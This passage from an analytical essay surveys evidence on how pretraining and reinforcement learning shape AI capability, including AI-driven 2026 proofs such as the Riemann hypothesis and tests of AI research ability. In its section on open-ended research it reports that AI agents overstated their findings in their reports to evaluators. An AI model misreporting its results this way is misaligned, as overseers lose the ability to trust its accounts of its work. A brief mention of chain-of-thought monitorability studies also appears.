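Two other studies looked at what a model has to know before RLVR can teach it to combine skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model first learned the separate skills by supervised fine-tuning and then practised combining them with reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on the hardest test on unfamiliar problems, compared with 10.5% when it learned from worked examples of the combined problems instead. The lower score suggests that it had mostly memorised the examples.

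*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning didn't teach models to combine skills they had learned only separately. Its problems were chains of small calculations, in which each result fed into the next. All the models learned the individual calculations, and some also saw worked examples of two-part chains. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts then greatly improved the models that had seen two-part chains, but didn't improve the others at all. The paper acknowledges a tension with earlier work, in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers did teach models to combine skills they already had.

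The most likely explanation is that RLVR needs the model to succeed occasionally. A model that has never chained two calculations may fail every attempt to chain three and so learn nothing. If it sometimes succeeds, training can extend the skill a long way. This would explain both results, although *Select and Improve* tested it only on artificial problems.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

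On long tasks, greater reliability becomes hard to distinguish from greater ability. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, any wrong step ruins it, and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. The model will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RLVR raises the rate to 99% per step, it will succeed about 13% of the time.

Training in this example only made the model more consistent at steps it could already do. By the strict definition, its ceiling hasn't moved, because the definition allows any number of tries. In practice, though, no one would sample 1.4 billion proofs to find a correct one. Real models can notice and fix mistakes, so their odds are better than in this example, but the chances of getting each step right still multiply over any long piece of work.

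Yue and colleagues used contest problems, which have much shorter solutions than most research problems, so their finding that a base model catches up within a few hundred attempts is a poor guide to longer work. This may partly explain why models solved open research problems in 2026, even if each step was within a base model's reach.

### What pretraining contributes

Several people in the field think that pretraining supplies most of the ability that RLVR starts from. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. The AI researcher Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge.

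Pachocki measures progress in pretraining by *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Small drops add up over a text. A year at the earlier rate makes a typical 100-token passage about nine times more probable to the model, and a year at the later rate makes it about six million times more probable.

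The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test set was small and that OpenAI's models have split text into tokens differently, which can distort the comparison.

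Pretraining changed little for several years, which makes the effect of later training easier to see. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the switch to models that reason before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. They had about the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. That gap is very large, since the best score in Epoch AI's list of leading models, which gives o3 a similar 147, rose by only about 11 points over the next 11 months.

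Reinforcement learning produced much of that gain, according to Lorica, but probably not all of it. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning within the same few months. One set of programming tasks, which allowed only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that setup. If that explains the lack of acceleration, some of the gains from RLVR are limited to tasks close to what the model practised. Capability scores mostly reflect average performance, so even a 22-point gap can't show how much the models' best performance improved.

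Tests that don't allow written reasoning show more clearly what pretraining adds. A reasoning model normally writes out its steps, and much of what RLVR improves is that writing. If the model has to answer at once, it must do the work internally. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when their base models predict text better, and that some changes to a model's design also help. The researchers link reinforcement learning to how well a model can control what its written reasoning looks like, which is a different ability.

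draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and also reports a strong correlation between a base model's log-perplexity and what the model can later do without written steps. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the correlation can't establish that better prediction is the only cause. It does suggest that pretraining adds reasoning ability as well as facts.

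### The effect of each stage on the average and the ceiling

Putting this together with the earlier evidence on tuning gives a rough account of each stage:

| Stage | Average quality | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Raises it, though much of the gain appears only after post-training | Raises it, and supplies most of what later stages build on |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Raises it if the examples are good | Can raise it if the examples come from a better source |
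| Preference tuning | Raises it by the raters' standards | No clear evidence of a rise, and unusual work becomes harder to reach |
| RLVR | Raises it a great deal on tasks like those in training | Little or no rise on short problems with light training, but a large practical rise on long tasks |

The entry for RLVR on long tasks is the least certain, because it rests partly on calculations of how success rates compound over many steps and on small experiments with chained problems. A direct test would compare a leading model with its base model on research problems, with thousands of attempts each, but only the companies that own those models could run it.

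The first row matters most for fiction, since no program can check whether a story is good. Better pretraining could give a model a better sense of what a great novelist would write next, and supervised fine-tuning on good books could then get the model to use that sense in its own writing. OpenAI's figures don't show whether this is happening, because they measure how well its models predict code.

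## Mathematics and science: work beyond what people had done

In 2023, the sceptics on LessWrong said that the hard part of science is developing the theory, and that models seemed bad at logic and mathematics. They had a good case for about two years. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought this result notable.

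Neither achievement was original theory. In 2026, though, models began to settle questions that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved his conjecture about the answer.

Square grids have many pairs of points the same distance apart. On a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four of them lie along its row and column, and the other eight are three steps one way and four steps the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². If we shrink the grid until that distance is 1, it has nearly six unit pairs per point, because each pair joins two points. Some longer distances give more neighbours. For example, a distance of √325, or about 18,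 gives 24, because 325 can be written as a sum of two squares in three ways. Bigger grids have room for longer distances, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. The Decoder reports that he offered $500 for a disproof. OpenAI's model found a value of ε for which this bound fails for arbitrarily large arrangements. Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, and the number theorist Will Sawin then showed that ε can be at least 0.014. At that value, the number of pairs per point doubles whenever the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. This growth is very slow, but the factor stays the same, whereas with Erdős's grids each doubling eventually takes a larger factor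 than the one before.

Quanta Magazine describes the construction as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. But a column published by the Mathematical Association of America argues that the model used ideas mathematicians had already explored, and that its contribution was a great deal of effort and a willingness to assume Erdős was wrong.

That may be right, but many human proofs also apply known ideas in unexpected places. According to the column itself, a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. In the experiments with invented facts, models trained only by imitation usually failed to combine even two facts from different experts.

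### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about a colouring puzzle. The solver gives each dot one of k colours. Each rule links two dots and pairs off their colours, so the colour of one dot determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, the solver can easily find it by picking a colour for one dot, following the rules from dot to dot, and starting again with another colour if this breaks a rule.

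Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard once even the best colouring breaks a few rules. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1%. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Khot's conjecture has consequences for a whole range of optimization problems, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*. Suppose a school wants to split its pupils into two groups that separate as many pairs of friends as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If Khot was right, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

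OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Aaronson published the messages she sent him that evening as she read the paper.

Proofs in this area usually write each colour in a *code*, a long string of bits with enough repetition that checking a few at random can reveal an invalid string. The best-known one, the long code, uses 2ᵏ bits to record one of k colours, so recording one of ten colours takes 1,024 bits. A *noise test* compares bits at closely related positions, which should usually agree. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The new code was neither the long code nor a known shorter one, and she called it alien.

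This is stronger evidence against the sceptics than the unit distance result, because the model seems to have built a tool that specialists didn't have. But the evidence rests on one expert's first impression. Moshkovitz still suspects that there is a proof using a more natural code, and she found the paper so badly written that she needed another AI model to work out its basic claims.

### The Riemann hypothesis

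The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number x had a 1 ÷ ln x chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that the gap between the expected and actual counts of primes up to n never grows much faster than √n. When n is a million, the gap is about 130 and √n is 1,000.

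Bernhard Riemann's own version was about the points where the zeta function equals zero. He thought that all of these zeros, apart from a family that is easy to list, lie on a single line. If none of the zeros outside that family is further than d from the line, the error in the prime count is at most about n^(1/2 + d).

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to be on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. By October, another AI proof had shown that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line, which limits the error to about n^(7/8). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks that is probably more Lean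 than people have ever written.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis whose wording experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. The volunteers ran these checkers on an inert copy in case the original contained malicious code.

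The proof is strong evidence that AI can help with the hardest problems, but weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites a report that the proof took months of expert guidance.

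It is also too early to judge how original the ideas are. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge didn't release them. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early look, the proof appears to draw on the full power of modern number theory. This leaves open how much Claude and Alpöge added to existing work.

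### How many problems, and of what kind

The figures for 2026 make it unlikely that language models' most impressive results were luck or came only from problems that happened to suit a machine. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which is a very high rate for open research problems.

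Some of the results were wrong, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Aaronson noted in November that several AI results had needed to be retracted, and that none of these had a Lean certificate.

LessWrong user djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Ranking problems this way guards against a company choosing obscure ones that nobody had tried very hard to solve.

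The same analysis tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A program can sometimes find one by searching, while a general proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI didn't rely on them more than people did.

Experts cared about many of these problems. One of the ten results OpenAI published in August concerned quantum parallel repetition. Henry Yuen, a quantum computing researcher, did some of his proudest work as a graduate student on that subject. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen writes that earlier AI results had been about problems he found cool or hadn't heard of, but that he viscerally felt the importance of these.

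*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors.

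That is close to a perfect score, so we can't tell from this test how much harder the calculations could get before the model failed. Each calculation was also well defined, so a physicist had already turned a vague question into a precise one. None of this is a new physical theory that survives experiments, which would be the equivalent in physics of work that lasts.

### Answers that experts did not expect

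The chess models that beat the players they learned from avoided individual players' mistakes but not shared ones. If language models did only this in mathematics, they would do badly wherever most experts were wrong.

Multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices, is a good test. With the school method, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by eight. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen found a method that reduced this factor to seven, and later methods reduced it to about 5.2. Many researchers were extremely confident that the true limit was four. In October, OpenAI's model found a method with a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI published a proof in November that no method can lower the factor further.

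Aaronson had never shared his colleagues' confidence, but he was astonished that anyone could prove a limit above four. He had expected this to be nearly as hard as P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. The October results also included a positive answer to a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Most researchers at the time expected a negative answer, and they were wrong, as Erdős was about unit distances.

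A model that repeated the majority view in its training text would have got all three wrong. It would have been right about the Unique Games Conjecture only if the majority was right, and Aaronson writes that many of Moshkovitz's colleagues doubted it. Unlike the chess imitators, the models could follow an argument to a conclusion that few people had expected.

### Research without a fixed target

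People posed all these problems and worked out exactly what would count as an answer. Most research also requires deciding what to try and judging whether the result is any good, and models do much worse at this.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a new way of training AI. The target was a recent method that people had invented and the models hadn't seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and Epoch AI compared its improvement with that of the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both models' reports overstated their findings. Two newer models already knew of the human method and did better, but still didn't fully solve the task.

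Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions whose human answers hadn't been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and people may be hard on a rival attempt at their own project. Still, the agents' weakness clearly wasn't in writing or running code.

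Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) used a wider set of tasks from the group's own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. None of six recent models met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks, so the benchmarks did not measure something that matters in real work.

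*TASTE* tests only whether a model can pick the better of two research proposals, and compares its choices with those of experienced AI safety researchers. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for people. That score may be partly luck, because a model that guessed on every pair would do at least as well about one time in 26, and picking the best of several scores makes a lucky result more likely. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The newer models are much better at mathematics, but that doesn't seem to have helped them judge proposals.

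### Ideas, judgement or persistence

Of the things models might be missing, persistence is the easiest to test for, because a user can ask for more effort. In July 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture. According to the conjecture, in any network that stays connected whichever single link is cut, a set of closed loops can cover every link exactly twice. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that telling the model not to give up made the difference. Gómez-Serrano's team had also found that AlphaEvolve did better with encouragement, though they didn't know why.

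In Epoch AI's research tasks, by contrast, models tended to rely on their first attempt. They evidently can persist, but they may stop early when they have no sign that the work is unfinished. Unlike a request for a good analysis, a request for a proof gives the model a clear standard for when to stop.

A lack of ideas is harder to rule out, but it can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI found that models reused existing ideas in its research tasks, and neither model rediscovered the training method. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which achieved only 15% of the human gain there, also proved a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for half a century. The newer models already had the key idea for the training method and still didn't fully solve the task.

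Poor judgement fits more of the evidence. The models in Epoch AI's study struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. The models in its October study overstated their results, and the *TASTE* scores were close to chance. Poor judgement can also look like a lack of ideas, because a model that can't tell a promising idea from a dull one will often pursue the dull one.

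Small differences in judgement add up over a project. Suppose a project involves five choices between two directions and succeeds only if all five are right. Someone who chooses correctly 77% of the time will succeed 27% of the time. At 60% the figure is 8%, and at 50% it is 3%. Real researchers can change course, but only if they notice that something has gone wrong.

In mathematics, a proof checker can supply much of this judgement because it rejects wrong proofs, even those the model rated as correct. Experiments on AI training give slower and less certain feedback, and each one costs money. Some of the gap may therefore come from the task rather than the model. Researchers could test this by giving models the same open-ended questions, with an expert who only says which of their ideas to pursue. If the results were then as good as the expert's own, judgement would be the main thing the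 models lacked.

### The medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

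Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had already given an example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down. In a post on 3 September, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters don't need the answer, because they already know how well their simulations work. He valued the problem for the further progress it could lead to, and worried that a solution generated mainly by AI, like the one OpenAI would announce five days later, might spoil it as a source of that progress.

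Some of the models' work clearly reached the highest human level by the standards mathematicians used before 2026. Solving a problem that has defeated everyone else has long been one of the surest ways for a mathematician to become famous. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the unit distance result would deserve publication in a top journal even if people had produced it without AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

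Mathematicians cared about understanding before AI, though. When Grigori Perelman won the Fields Medal in 2006 after proving the Poincaré conjecture, the citation praised his insights into a geometric process called Ricci flow and didn't mention the conjecture. Other mathematicians could read his papers, fill in the details and use his methods.

AI proofs differ a lot in this respect. People shortened the unit distance proof and improved its result within weeks, so it seems to have added to their understanding in the usual way. Tao ranks three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people have digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, an older description of fluids, ranks first and comes with a readable paper. A new Navier–Stokes proof is second, with a clear strategy but a paper that needs more work. The Riemann proof is last because it exists only as code.

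Torres describes a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still establish the result, but someone who reads the paper may be studying a different argument that no program has checked.

The medallists have identified a real weakness in some of this work. A proof that no one can follow settles a question but gives mathematicians little to build on, at least until someone explains it. For the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson expects that explanation to take years. Explaining mathematics well is also more like writing than calculation, because the quality of an explanation depends on its reader.

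### How the companies trained these models

OpenAI described the model behind the unit distance result as a general-purpose reasoning model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said it hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or designed it to search through proof strategies. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei had earlier credited the company's olympiad result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to giving the model more computing power while it worked on an answer.

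A later internal model produced the October results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says training began on 28 August 2026, and that by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company had announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September, 11 days after training began. That is too fast for people to have taught the model each field separately, which suggests that most of its ability was general. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for the Riemann hypothesis.

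The companies don't seem to have published the details that matter most for the ceiling claim, including what text the models learned from, how much of their training was reinforcement learning, and how much computing went into each answer. A single prompt can start a very long search, so the October success rate of 9% doesn't show how many attempts the model made.

The results therefore show that a system built on a text predictor can go beyond what any person had done, but not that text prediction alone is enough. To test that, a company would have to give the base model the same open problems and very many attempts, and check the attempts with Lean. No company appears to have published such a test.
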